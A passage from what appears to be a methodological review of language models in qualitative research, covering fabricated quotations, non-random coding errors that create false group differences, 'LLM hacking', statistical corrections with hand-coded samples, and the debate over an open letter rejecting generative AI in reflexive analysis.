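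In the Ugandan study, women described their days in terms of "digging" and carrying a "jerrycan". Versa's analyses kept the idea of physical activity but lost both words, along with some of the emotion. For example, one excerpt includes people telling a woman that she is meant to die, but stops just before she says that she asked herself why she did not kill herself. Hill and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the focus group. The models recorded that people wanted to meet others with the same condition, but inferred little about what such company meant to them. The models also treated impersonal care mainly as a fault in the system's design, while the human analysts wrote about how it felt to the patient.

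### Invented and altered quotations

Qualitative reports depend on quotations, which let readers judge whether a theme fits what people said. Hill and colleagues checked all 168 passages that the three models gave as evidence in the inductive task.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | QualiGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages offered | 34 | 79 | 55 |
| Full match | 31 | 71 | 45 |
| Partial match | 2 | 0 | 3 |
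| A facilitator's words | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| No match | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only two passages had no basis in the transcript or did not support the code, an average rate of 1.2 per cent across the models. Counting every kind of error raises the average to 12.4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from passages spoken by a facilitator, even though the transcript labelled the speakers. A search of the transcript will find such a passage, but using it presents the researchers' words as evidence of what patients think.

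Versa did much worse. Its inductive run illustrated the two themes with eight passages in quotation marks, half of which appear nowhere in the interviews. One begins "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress", which no woman would say of herself. It reads like a line from one of Versa's own summaries and probably is one, because the final step condensed those summaries without returning to the transcripts. In the run with the human codebook, two of the eleven quotations were paraphrases and another was attributed to the wrong woman.

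Other studies with older or smaller models also report invented quotations. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues describe them in studies that used Mistral 7B and ChatGPT-3.5. Montes and colleagues got invented passages with their first prompts, so they required an interview and line number for every quotation and checked each one against the transcript. Hill and colleagues found no unsupported passages in their check of ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so better models and procedures seem to be removing outright invention faster than other failures.

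Quotations that are genuine but poorly chosen are harder to remove. Versa quoted the woman with the cloths as saying that new neighbours worried her and that "Whoever passes smells them", but it left out the part about the cloths, so a reader cannot tell what smells or why.

### Running the analysis again

Because a model's output varies, some researchers run the same analysis several times and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of quality. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026) had three models each analyse one interview six times. In the interview, a therapist described combining art therapy with the drug ketamine. Average agreement between runs (κ) was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, values that the paper calls "almost perfect".

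The themes were less stable than a κ of 0.91 suggests. Jain and colleagues called a theme a "consensus" if it appeared in at least half of the runs. Of Gemini's six consensus themes, two appeared in five runs, one in four and three in only three. For these six, two runs picked at random would agree only half the time on whether a given theme was present. That is hard to reconcile with the κ unless it rests on a looser way of matching themes. Of the 15 consensus themes from all three models, only one appeared in every run.

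Even perfect agreement between runs would be weak evidence that a theme is right. Six runs of a model share the same training, prompt and transcript and differ only in the random selection of words, whereas six human analysts would also differ in background. Suppose that the nurse was being ironic, and that on each run the model has a 90 per cent chance of coding her answer as "satisfaction" and a 10 per cent chance of coding it as "ironic complaint". In six runs, the wrong code will win a majority about 98 per cent of the time. Extra runs make that majority more likely, because they bring the result closer to the model's usual answer, whether or not it is correct. Jain and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, and they had no human analysis of the interview to compare with the model's.

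Repeated runs are more useful to a researcher who also reads the results that appear in only a few of them. In the same example, "ironic complaint" has a 47 per cent chance of appearing at least once in six runs. A rule that keeps only results that appear in at least half the runs would almost always discard it, but a researcher who saw it once could go back and listen to the recording.

### What the models noticed

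Models sometimes notice things that people miss. One participant in Hill and colleagues' focus group asked of the proposed tool, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?" The models coded this as a need for flexible, adaptive programmes, while only one of the two human analysts coded it separately. All three models scored 5 for this idea and both humans scored 3. The idea is useful to anyone designing the tool, and the people may have missed it because they were focusing on how illness felt. Montes and colleagues' experts also credited the models with understanding metaphors and drawing out contradictions, so the weakness with deeper meaning is only a tendency.

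Some apparent discoveries are things that the researchers had considered and left out. Versa had a code for "multiple surgeries" that the Ugandan study's human codebook lacked. The researchers had chosen not to distinguish between operations because women who had had several did not always say which one they were describing. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both found a prominent theme of nurses as "heroes", which the human researcher had deliberately omitted. When applying detailed codes, the models also marked nearly every instance of an idea, while the human coders marked those that mattered to the story. A list of everything present is a good way to find blind spots, provided that someone who knows the material reviews it and can explain why a theme such as "heroes" should be included or left out.

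## How coding errors change a study's conclusions

Researchers with hundreds of coded interviews usually want to count the codes. They may report that 40 per cent of participants expressed a view, or that refugees expressed it more often than their neighbours did. Any coding errors then become part of these figures, where readers cannot see them. The harm depends on whose interviews contain the errors. Errors that are more common for some kinds of participant or text than for others, called non-random errors, can make groups appear to differ when they do not, or hide a real difference.

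Suppose the island team extends its study to compare nurses who work alone with nurses in large city hospitals, and those who work alone tend to phrase their complaints as praise. A model that codes this praise as satisfaction will miscode a few city nurses and many isolated ones. The team will then conclude that isolated nurses are happier with their rotas, when they are only more careful about how they complain.

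### A false gap between two groups

In a larger invented example, a team interviews 500 refugees and 500 people from their host community. In each group, 40 per cent say they want to move abroad, and the model correctly identifies 90 per cent of them. Among those who did not express this view, the model wrongly codes 10 per cent of the hosts and 30 per cent of the refugees as wanting to move, perhaps because the refugees' interviews were translated less accurately.

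| | Hosts | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 500 | 500 |
| People who express the view | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, the model finds | 180 | 180 |
| People the model wrongly adds | 30 | 90 |
| Model's count | 210 (42%) | 270 (54%) |

The model's coding produces a gap of 12 points where there is none. A significance test does not detect this error. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance between samples of participants, is about 3 points, so a 12-point gap is highly statistically significant. Interviewing more people makes the false gap appear even more significant, because the standard error shrinks but the gap does not.

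The usual checks on coding quality would not reveal the problem either. The model codes 84 per cent of the 1,000 interviews correctly, and its Cohen's kappa is 0.68, which many teams would accept. The team would have to calculate accuracy separately for each group to see that it is 90 per cent for hosts and 78 per cent for refugees.

If the model had made errors at the same rates in both groups, it could not have invented a gap. The share it reports for a group is

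reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

where the hit rate is the share of true cases that the model finds and the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly adds. When both rates are equal across the groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

reported gap = true gap × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent in both groups, a real gap of 10 points appears as 7, and a gap of zero stays at zero. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the same distinction for statistical models in general, noting that small random errors mainly weaken a result, while errors that follow a pattern can mislead however much data the team collects. Patterned errors can also hide a real difference. If 55 per cent of the hosts and 40 per cent of the refugees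 wanted to move abroad, the model's coding in the example would give 54 per cent for both.

Early studies of language models as coders focused on accuracy. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, tested 13 models on 25 tasks and concluded that they could assist human coders but were often too inaccurate to replace them. They also suggested, with reservations, that 70 per cent accuracy might be enough for some low-stakes or aggregate analyses. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, checked this suggestion on 17 of the same datasets. When the model Flan-UL2 labelled texts as misinformation or not, it was right 78 per cent of the time, but the share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points. Confidence intervals that should have contained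 the true share 95 per cent of the time did so less than 1 per cent of the time when they relied on the model's labels.

### Refugees and hosts in Bangladesh

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found such errors in language models' coding of interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The article appeared online in 2025 and in print in August 2026, but the experiments are older. The 2023 preprint gives detailed results for GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, and the published article adds Llama 3 to its keywords. These models have since been superseded, so their error rates are little guide to those of current models, but the method for testing whether errors are random still applies.

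The researchers had 2,407 interviews in which parents described their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of these interviews. The codes separated ambitions, which are concrete (becoming a doctor), from aspirations, which concern values (living with dignity). The models received a definition and four worked examples for each of 19 codes, then coded one answer at a time.

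Ashwin and colleagues tested whether each model's errors were random. They compared the model's codes with the sociologists' and ran a regression, which estimates how well several characteristics together predict an outcome, in this case the model's error. The characteristics included the participant's refugee status, sex, age, education, income, number of children and experience of trauma. An F-test then showed whether these characteristics predicted the errors better than chance would. If errors are random, knowing that a participant is a refugee does not help predict them. In the invented example it would help a great deal, because the model overstates the hosts' share by 2 points and the refugees' by 14.

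For many of the 19 codes, the language models' errors were clearly related to who was speaking, and this changed the findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child. In GPT-3.5's coding, that significant difference disappeared, and refugees were slightly less likely than hosts to do so. GPT-3.5's coding also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' coding gave no evidence of this. Both results would have misled an aid organisation planning schools in the camps.

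The models also applied most codes too often, some more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as common in GPT-3.5's. A researcher using GPT-3.5's coding would have concluded that the population was far more secular than the sociologists found.

Ashwin and colleagues compared the language models with iQual, a method that some of them had helped to develop. For each code, iQual trains a small classifier only on the interviews that the sociologists coded, then applies it to the rest. iQual's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.54 on interviews held back for testing, against 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.30 for both versions of Llama 2. The F-test showed evidence of non-random error for only one of iQual's 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

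A team needs good human codes to find out whether a language model's errors are random. Ashwin and colleagues argue that a team with such codes may do better to train a small classifier on them than to use the language model. This was a strong argument in 2023, but their classifier, iQual, had a low F1 score (0.54), and a current language model might well beat it. The comparison also assumes the sociologists coded correctly. If they had read refugees' answers less generously than hosts', iQual would have learned to do the same, and the F-test would not have detected the bias.

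### Models that err in opposite directions

People tend to shift their survey answers towards what sounds acceptable, a habit called social-desirability bias. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for a similar pattern in the labels that three small open models gave to tweets.

| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets labelled hate speech | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
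| Share labelled as opposing abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

The direction of error depended on the model. Mistral labelled 60 per cent of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Zephyr used such labels too rarely. In a separate set of tweets, it missed 73 per cent of the offensive ones and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the rest. A team that switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a study of online hatred could report a steep rise in hate speech caused entirely by the switch. On abortion, all three models made the same error, labelling tweets that opposed it as neutral. If the same happened with interviews, participants with firm views would look more moderate than they are.

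Zephyr's perfect total for hate speech is misleading. It missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the others, but the two kinds of error cancelled out. At these error rates, they cancel only when about 43 per cent of the tweets are hateful. Zephyr would label 33 per cent of tweets as hateful for a group of users whose true share was 20 per cent, and 51 per cent for a group whose true share was 60 per cent. The measured gap between the groups would be 18 points instead of 40, even though the model had passed a check on its overall total.

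Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 44 to 37 per cent, further from the truth. Asking for brief reasoning first raised it to 54 per cent, still 14 points too low, and the same request made Qwen2.5's estimate slightly worse. Current models are far larger and probably label such tweets better. Kotte could not tell which part of the models' training caused their errors, so a team cannot guess the direction of its own model's errors without human labels for comparison.

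### Conclusions that depend on the model and prompt

A team has to choose a model, a prompt and settings, and several choices may be equally defensible. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) coined the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from these choices, intentionally or not. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

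Baumann and colleagues collected 37 coding tasks from published datasets, most of them using tweets, news, party manifestos or survey answers that people had already labelled. They then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with at least five prompts per task. The researchers tested every hypothesis on the human labels and again on each set of model labels, and counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the human labels.

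Labels from the best model, GPT-4o, showed a difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed it in 4 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 31 per cent wrong conclusions is the average of these two error rates, 26 and 36 per cent, not the share of published studies that are wrong. The smallest models led to wrong conclusions in about 50 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 53 per cent from random labelling.

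The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for recognising humour to more than 65 per cent for classifying political ideology with some models. It was highest for results close to the conventional threshold of significance. Accurate labelling reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. In 94 per cent of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, and in 98 per cent of the cases with a real difference, at least one hid it. With only the seven best models, the figures were still 70 and 68 per cent. Readers can't tell from the finished article how many combinations the researcher tried.

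Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. A team therefore cannot argue that a task is safe to automate because its own coders agreed. The evidence for this is limited, however, because the researchers had removed texts on which coders disagreed. Most of the tasks with a known level of agreement were left with perfect agreement, so a link would have been hard to detect.

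The study also counts a change from just below the threshold of significance to just above it as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimate barely moves. Baumann and colleagues report that their figures changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. None of the 18 models is current. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk for Llama 3.1 from 37 to 32 per cent. The models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but a few errors can still be concentrated in one group.

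*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their plan in advance and commit to running it on a model that has not yet come out. This makes deliberate hacking harder because they cannot choose a prompt for the result it gives. In the paper's test, six of seven combinations of choices that had produced a false result with an existing model no longer did so with the next eligible model. The protocol offers less protection against a misreading that old and new models share than against deliberate selection.

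### Correcting the count

A team can remove the false gap between refugees and hosts without finding a better model, as long as people code a random sample of the same interviews. The method comes from older work on missing data. Egami and colleagues adapted it to text under the name design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected label = model label + (R/π) × (human label − model label)

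Each label is 1 if the interview expresses the view and 0 if it does not. R is 1 if a person coded the interview and 0 otherwise, and π is the interview's chance of entering the hand-coded sample. If nobody hand-coded an interview, the formula uses the model's label unchanged. If somebody did, the formula multiplies the model's error by 1/π, because each hand-coded interview represents 1/π interviews in the full set.

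The formula works because R equals 1 in a proportion π of all the samples that the team might have drawn. R/π therefore averages 1, and the corrected label averages

model label + (human label − model label) = human label

The model's label cancels out, whatever errors the model makes. This requires the team to pick the interviews for human coding at random, to know each interview's probability of being picked, and to give every interview a probability above zero. A sample chosen for being the hardest or most interesting interviews does not meet these conditions.

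In the example, people code 100 of the 500 interviews in each group, so π is 0.2 and 1/π is 5. An average sample gives the following result.

| | Hosts | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Model's count | 210 | 270 |
| Missed cases in the hand-coded 100 | 4 | 4 |
| False cases in the hand-coded 100 | 6 | 18 |
| Correction: 5 × (missed − false) | −10 | −70 |
| Corrected count | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |

The correction removes the gap, but the corrected labels make sense only in total. An interview that the model wrongly coded as 1 now has the value 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, so a researcher cannot use the corrected labels to find the interviews that express the view.

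The correction adds uncertainty, because a sample of 100 may contain more or fewer errors than average, and the formula multiplies any excess or shortfall by five. The difference between the human and the model label has a variance of about 0.10 among hosts and about 0.20 among refugees. Dividing each variance by the 100 hand-coded interviews in that group, and multiplying by 0.8 because people have already coded a fifth of the material, gives two results that add up to 0.0024. The square root is a standard error of about 5 points. Combined with the 3 points from the choice of participants, this gives the corrected gap a standard error of about 6 points.

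With a standard error of 6 points, the team will rarely report a gap that does not exist, but it will miss a real gap of 10 points more than half the time. A team that hand-coded all 1,000 interviews would find that gap about nine times in ten.

Without the model's labels, the hand-coded interviews would still give a standard error of about 7 points. Adding the labels improves precision as much as hand-coding roughly 40 more interviews in each group, and a model with half as many errors would improve it as much as hand-coding about 120 more. A better model therefore reduces the amount of hand-coding needed for the correction, but the team can only tell how good its model is from the hand-coded sample.

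With rare codes, the simple formula can make the estimate less precise. Suppose 5 per cent of interviews express a view, and the model finds most of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The model's errors then vary more than the code itself, and the team would get a more precise estimate from the hand-coded interviews alone. The full method of Egami and colleagues reduces this risk by using the hand-coded sample to train a second, simpler model. This model predicts the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text, and its prediction replaces the language model's label in the formula. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses both forms and describes the simpler one as being in the style of prediction-powered inference, a closely related method.

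*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free packages for this, including dsl for R and ppi_py for Python. Deciding how much to code by hand is harder. Precision depends mainly on the number of hand-coded interviews and much less on their share of the total. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* considers 5 to 10 per cent of the material sufficient. That may be true of 100,000 social media posts, but in the example 5 per cent would be only 25 interviews in each group, and the standard error would rise to about 11 points.

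Hand coding is expensive, so Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a way to do without it. Their method combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, such as those from a GPT model, a Claude model and an open model, and uses the pattern of agreement among them to estimate how often each is wrong. It assumes that errors in the different sets are unrelated after accounting for the true label and measurable features of the text, such as length and style.

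This assumption is hard to believe for the nurse's "wonderful", because models that take praise at face value will make the same mistake on the same passages. A team with four or more sets of labels can test the assumption indirectly, but Egami and Shin warn that passing the test does not prove it. They recommend collecting some hand-coded labels whenever the assumption is in serious doubt.

### False positives and missed effects

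Egami and colleagues found that, with 100 hand-coded texts, the correction reduced the average error in the misinformation task from 9 points to almost zero, and the confidence intervals contained the true figure 96 per cent of the time. The corrected estimates were also typically closer to the truth than estimates from the 100 hand-coded texts alone. In a study of which American legislators propose economic bills, the typical error was 14 per cent smaller than with hand coding alone.

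Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. When they used 100 human labels and no model, about 10 per cent of the cases with no real difference produced a false positive. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, the figure was 30 to 38 per cent. The correction methods greatly reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5 per cent, but they missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, about 20 per cent of conclusions were wrong, and every method that used models did worse on average.

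The comparison with the uncorrected mixture makes the corrections look worse than they are. Uncorrected labels detect more real differences partly because they produce significant results more readily, even where no difference exists. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off between detecting real differences and avoiding false ones is inherent in the statistics, not a failure of the methods. The comparison with human labels alone is a more serious problem for the corrections, because it suggests that for many tasks the models' labels added little after correction. This is mathematically expected when a model makes many errors, as most of these 18 models did on the harder tasks.

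*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that the performance of design-based supervised learning varied between datasets. It found no obvious property of the data, including agreement between the experts and the model, that predicted when the method would do badly. A team that has a random hand-coded sample can calculate its result both with and without the model's labels, since both estimates are free of the model's bias. It should decide beforehand which estimate to report, because choosing after seeing the results would make LLM hacking possible.

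Whether a false positive or a missed effect is worse depends on how the result will be used. Baumann and colleagues advise using corrected labels or human labels alone for claims of a new discovery, and accept an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels where missing a real effect would be worse. In interview research, a false positive is more often the worse error. A false finding that refugees want to leave could affect how officials treat them, while a missed difference of a few points usually matters less. The uncorrected mixture is safest for finding leads that somebody will then check by reading the interviews.

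### Studies that do not count

The correction estimates the count that the human coders would have reached if they had coded everything. Any misreadings by those coders remain in the count, and the confidence interval doesn't account for them. Egami and colleagues list this dependence on the quality of the human labels as a limitation of their method. The correction also helps small studies less, because a team with forty interviews would need to hand-code most of them to get a useful estimate and might as well code them all.

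In a reflexive study, the model's coding error cannot be calculated, because there is no single correct label to compare the model's label with. The study's argument also does not depend on totals. For example, a theme about complaints phrased as praise could rest on the accounts of three nurses, if those accounts are rich enough, and showing that 14 per cent of participants did the same would not strengthen it.

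Many qualitative reports make claims about frequency without giving numbers. A sentence such as "most participants welcomed the rota" or "refugees spoke more often of leaving" compares frequencies, and non-random coding errors can make it false, just as they can make a percentage wrong. The same errors can affect a researcher who never compares groups but asks a model to collect every passage about complaints before reading them. If the model misses the complaints of nurses who work alone, the researcher will read everyone else's complaints and can find the missing ones only by going back to the full interviews.

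## Whether a model can take part in interpretation

In late 2025, several hundred reflexive researchers rejected language models for reasons that would still apply if the models made fewer errors. Since then, the debate has been about who interprets the data, and whether a researcher who works with a model is still interpreting the data herself.

### The open letter

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter that sets out the position of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. It appeared in *Qualitative Inquiry* in December 2025, and its five authors include Braun and Clarke. "Generative AI" covers systems that produce text, images or sound, but in this debate it nearly always means language models.

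The methodological argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reflexive analysis needs a subjective researcher who has a position in the world and examines how it shapes the analysis.
2. A model has no such position and makes no meaning, because it only predicts text from statistical patterns.
3. A model therefore has no place in reflexive analysis.

In a critical response, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) quotes the signatories as calling the technology "inappropriate in all phases", including initial coding.

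That is broader than the two premises allow. If they are true, a model cannot be the reflexive researcher, but researchers could still use one, just as they use notebooks in every phase even though a notebook has no position in the world. The signatories also need to show that any use of a model replaces some of the researcher's own interpretation. Braun and Clarke give a reason to think it does in a 2023 editorial, which Glessmer (2026) quotes in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*. They describe coding as "an inherently interpretative practice" and reject the idea that it can ever be accurate. On this view, an analyst has no purely clerical stage to hand over. If a model labels the island nurse's answer "satisfaction with the rota", the label reflects only one of the two readings of that answer, and so will any theme that uses it.

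Many researchers who are cautious about models would not go this far. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues concluded from their review of health research that models can support early analysis while researchers keep responsibility for interpretation. That advice assumes that early analysis and interpretation are separate, which Braun and Clarke deny. Their reason is a stronger objection to a model that assigns the codes than to one that comments on codes the researcher has already made.

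The letter has two further grounds. One, as reported in Bond University's *Scholars reject AI in qualitative research* (2025), is that "qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice". This is a value judgement, which someone could hold even if models interpreted interviews better than people do. The other ground is harm to the environment and to workers in the Global South.

### Position and meaning

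Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that reflexive analysis needs a researcher with a standpoint. The disagreement is about what a model lacks and how much that matters.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, discuss the AI interviewer that Anthropic used with about 81,000 people. They argue that it has no position in relation to the research because it has no body, identity or life history, and that prompting it to speak as "one woman to another" does not give it one. They add that a system without a personal viewpoint is not neutral, since its training text carries the stereotypes and worldviews of its time. A model's readings are therefore slanted, but it has no life history that could explain the slant. A researcher who has worked hospital weekends can draw on that experience to explain why she hears a complaint in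 "some Sundays". A model will also give a reason if asked, and a better model will give a more convincing one, but the reason will not come from experience of the work.

The claim that models make no meaning is harder to assess. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026), Nguyen and Welch attribute the limits of these systems to their basic design. De Paoli quotes their view that these limits "cannot be mitigated through technical improvements, prompt engineering, or scaling efforts". As a prediction about the quality of the output, this looks doubtful. In the blind comparison of codes for educators' messages, the expert usually preferred a human's codes to GPT-4o's, but usually preferred the newer Claude Opus 4.8's codes to the human's. The claim may instead be about whether any understanding lies behind the output, which comparing codes cannot confirm or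 refute.

De Paoli thinks the second version is the wrong question. He borrows from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine's answers from a person's. De Paoli asks whether a researcher and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. When a colleague told him that models would never understand sarcasm or irony, he answered that he knows many people who don't, and has never doubted that they are people. That is a fair reply to anyone who would disqualify a model for missing the nurse's irony, because a human coder can miss it too, but it doesn't address the objection that an analyst should be able to say where her reading comes from.

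### A failed test and a better one

In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) had Microsoft's Copilot analyse five published datasets and compared the results with the original findings. One dataset came from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, which included 12 parents and 21 practitioners. By De Paoli's account, Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents. It made up seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

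De Paoli blames the team's procedure, which gave Copilot all the transcripts at once and asked for every step of thematic analysis in a single prompt. In December 2025 he repeated the analysis with GPT-4o, by then an old model, giving it one interview at a time and separating the steps. This produced themes for both groups. He checked 21 of the 273 quotations and traced all 21 to the transcripts, though GPT-4o had left words out of four. In one of these, a practitioner says that childcare "again is a basic" that the service needs to provide. GPT-4o dropped the quoted words and joined the rest into one smooth sentence, losing the practitioner's judgement that childcare is basic.

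De Paoli's result is good evidence that the fabricated quotations came largely from a poor procedure. It does much less to answer the letter, because the signatories could accept every number in his paper and keep their position. His themes for the parents include "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", where the published study had the more pointed subtheme of coping by putting up a façade. He matched his themes to the published ones himself, mostly from their labels. He did not set out to produce a reflexive analysis, and he says he doesn't think the system did a better job than the original researchers.

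De Paoli cites one reply from an author of the letter, Deborah Lupton. Responding to comments on the letter in an online post, she asked rhetorically, "AI Worship: the new Religion". This description may fit a few enthusiasts, but it does not answer the objection that the letter's conclusion goes further than its premises support.

### Who leads the analysis

The formal replies mostly accept the letter's worries but reject its ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can legitimately support reflexive work if the researcher uses it critically and stays in control. They compare it with the software that researchers already use. The comparison is only partly right. When Eileen Joy coded her child protection interviews in NVivo, the program stored and arranged labels that she had thought of, whereas a language model proposes the labels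 itself. This makes it closer to a colleague than to a filing system, although it cannot take responsibility for its suggestions as a colleague can.

Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, endorses the concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but denies that they justify rejecting every use. She proposes that researchers instead debate epistemic authority, which is the standing to decide what the data show and the duty to answer for that decision, and that they distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. This distinction is useful because the same model can be used in either kind of analysis. A researcher who asks for passages that contradict her theme and then judges them is leading the analysis, whereas one who asks for the themes and only copyedits them is not, even if the methods section says that a human was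 in control throughout.

A different reply is that the letter's target is too broad. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer argue in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* (2026) that "generative AI" covers a range of models, many of which researchers can run and configure on their own machines. They want researchers to practise "technological reflexivity", which includes recording prompts, watching for the model's biases and checking its output against held-back material. This answers objections about company secrecy well, but it doesn't help with the objection about position, because an open model has no more of a life history than a closed one.

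*Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes categorical refusal. In *Clarifying the debate over AI in qualitative research*, Berdou (2026) calls a total ban unrealistic because it may soon be like asking people not to use the internet. She is probably right, but using AI could still be bad for the research even if it is unavoidable.

Some defenders go further and say models make researchers more reflexive. Goh (2026) writes in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* that AI can "provoke" reflexivity without having it. Goh runs a company that sells an AI tool for qualitative research, so he has an interest in the answer. His best example is a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions, in which the system counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed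 the anecdote, wrongly in Goh's view, and the disagreement made them re-examine what they counted as reasoning.

Goh also reports that the system in that study agreed with the experts 96 per cent of the time. Neither the signatories nor some of their critics would be impressed by this figure. Nguyen-Trung and Friese, whose 2026 article Glessmer summarises, think that using agreement rates to prove that AI works in reflexive research repeats the old mistake of judging one kind of study by the standards of another. They also think it is misguided to ask a model to code line by line, because people code to make up for limited memory. They would have the researcher use the model to question the data. The model would supply passages, summaries and contrasts, and the researcher would work out what they mean and why they matter.

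In their defence they cite Friese's argument that "reflexivity is not a state of cognitive isolation", since researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues. Ahluwalia, Wilde and colleagues (2026), in *From bullshit to friction*, similarly treat reflexive analysis as thinking spread across people and tools. Glessmer is only partly persuaded. She would use a model to find a remark she half remembers, but she distrusts its summaries, which sound plausible enough that a researcher short of time may stop questioning them.

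### Opacity and missing records

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reach a conclusion as negative as the letter's, but for different reasons, and they apply it to qualitative research in general. They rely on dependability and confirmability, the two standards an outside auditor checks. Companies do not disclose what data they trained a model on or how they configured it, so a researcher cannot examine her main instrument. Most studies also fail to report details such as the model, its settings or the prompts. A model's output can be wrong, so somebody has to check it for both false codes and missing ones. Finding missing codes means reading everything, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

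These problems differ in how easily researchers could fix them. Poor reporting is the researchers' own fault, and they can correct it without any change in the technology. Using an open model removes some of the secrecy. Even with an open model, though, nobody can follow in detail how billions of numbers turned the nurse's answer into "satisfaction". De Paoli replies that people trust plenty of things whose workings they cannot see, such as aeroplanes. But engineers test aeroplanes against an agreed outcome, and reflexive researchers have no agreed outcome against which to test a theme.

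Auditors can't observe a human analyst's thinking, so they examine the record, which shows the passage, the label, the reasons for it and any changes of mind. A researcher can keep such a record whether or not a model suggested the label. If she can only write "the model proposed it and it seemed right", the analysis is weak, and full access to the model's workings would not fix it.

The time needed to check a model's output also depends on the task. It is a serious objection to having a model code forty interviews that the researcher hasn't read, but a weak one if she only wants a second opinion on three sentences she knows well.

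### Harm to the environment and to workers

The letter's ethical argument would stand even if all its methodological arguments failed. The signatories object to the environmental damage that AI systems cause and to the treatment of the workers who filter toxic content for these systems. According to Glessmer, in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, they argue that researchers should not overlook this harm to other people, and that their other two points make it even harder to excuse. The connection makes sense, because no harm is justified if a model contributes nothing to an analysis, and otherwise researchers have to weigh the harm against the contribution.

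Among the critics, Goh says that the ethical and environmental objection deserves attention, and Greenhalgh would address these risks through rules and oversight rather than abstention. A small model on the researcher's own computer probably uses less energy than a large hosted one, but running it locally doesn't help workers whom a company underpaid while building it. The objection also applies well beyond reflexive analysis. A researcher who gives up models for coding on these grounds should also consider whether to give up automatic transcription and the model that polishes her English.

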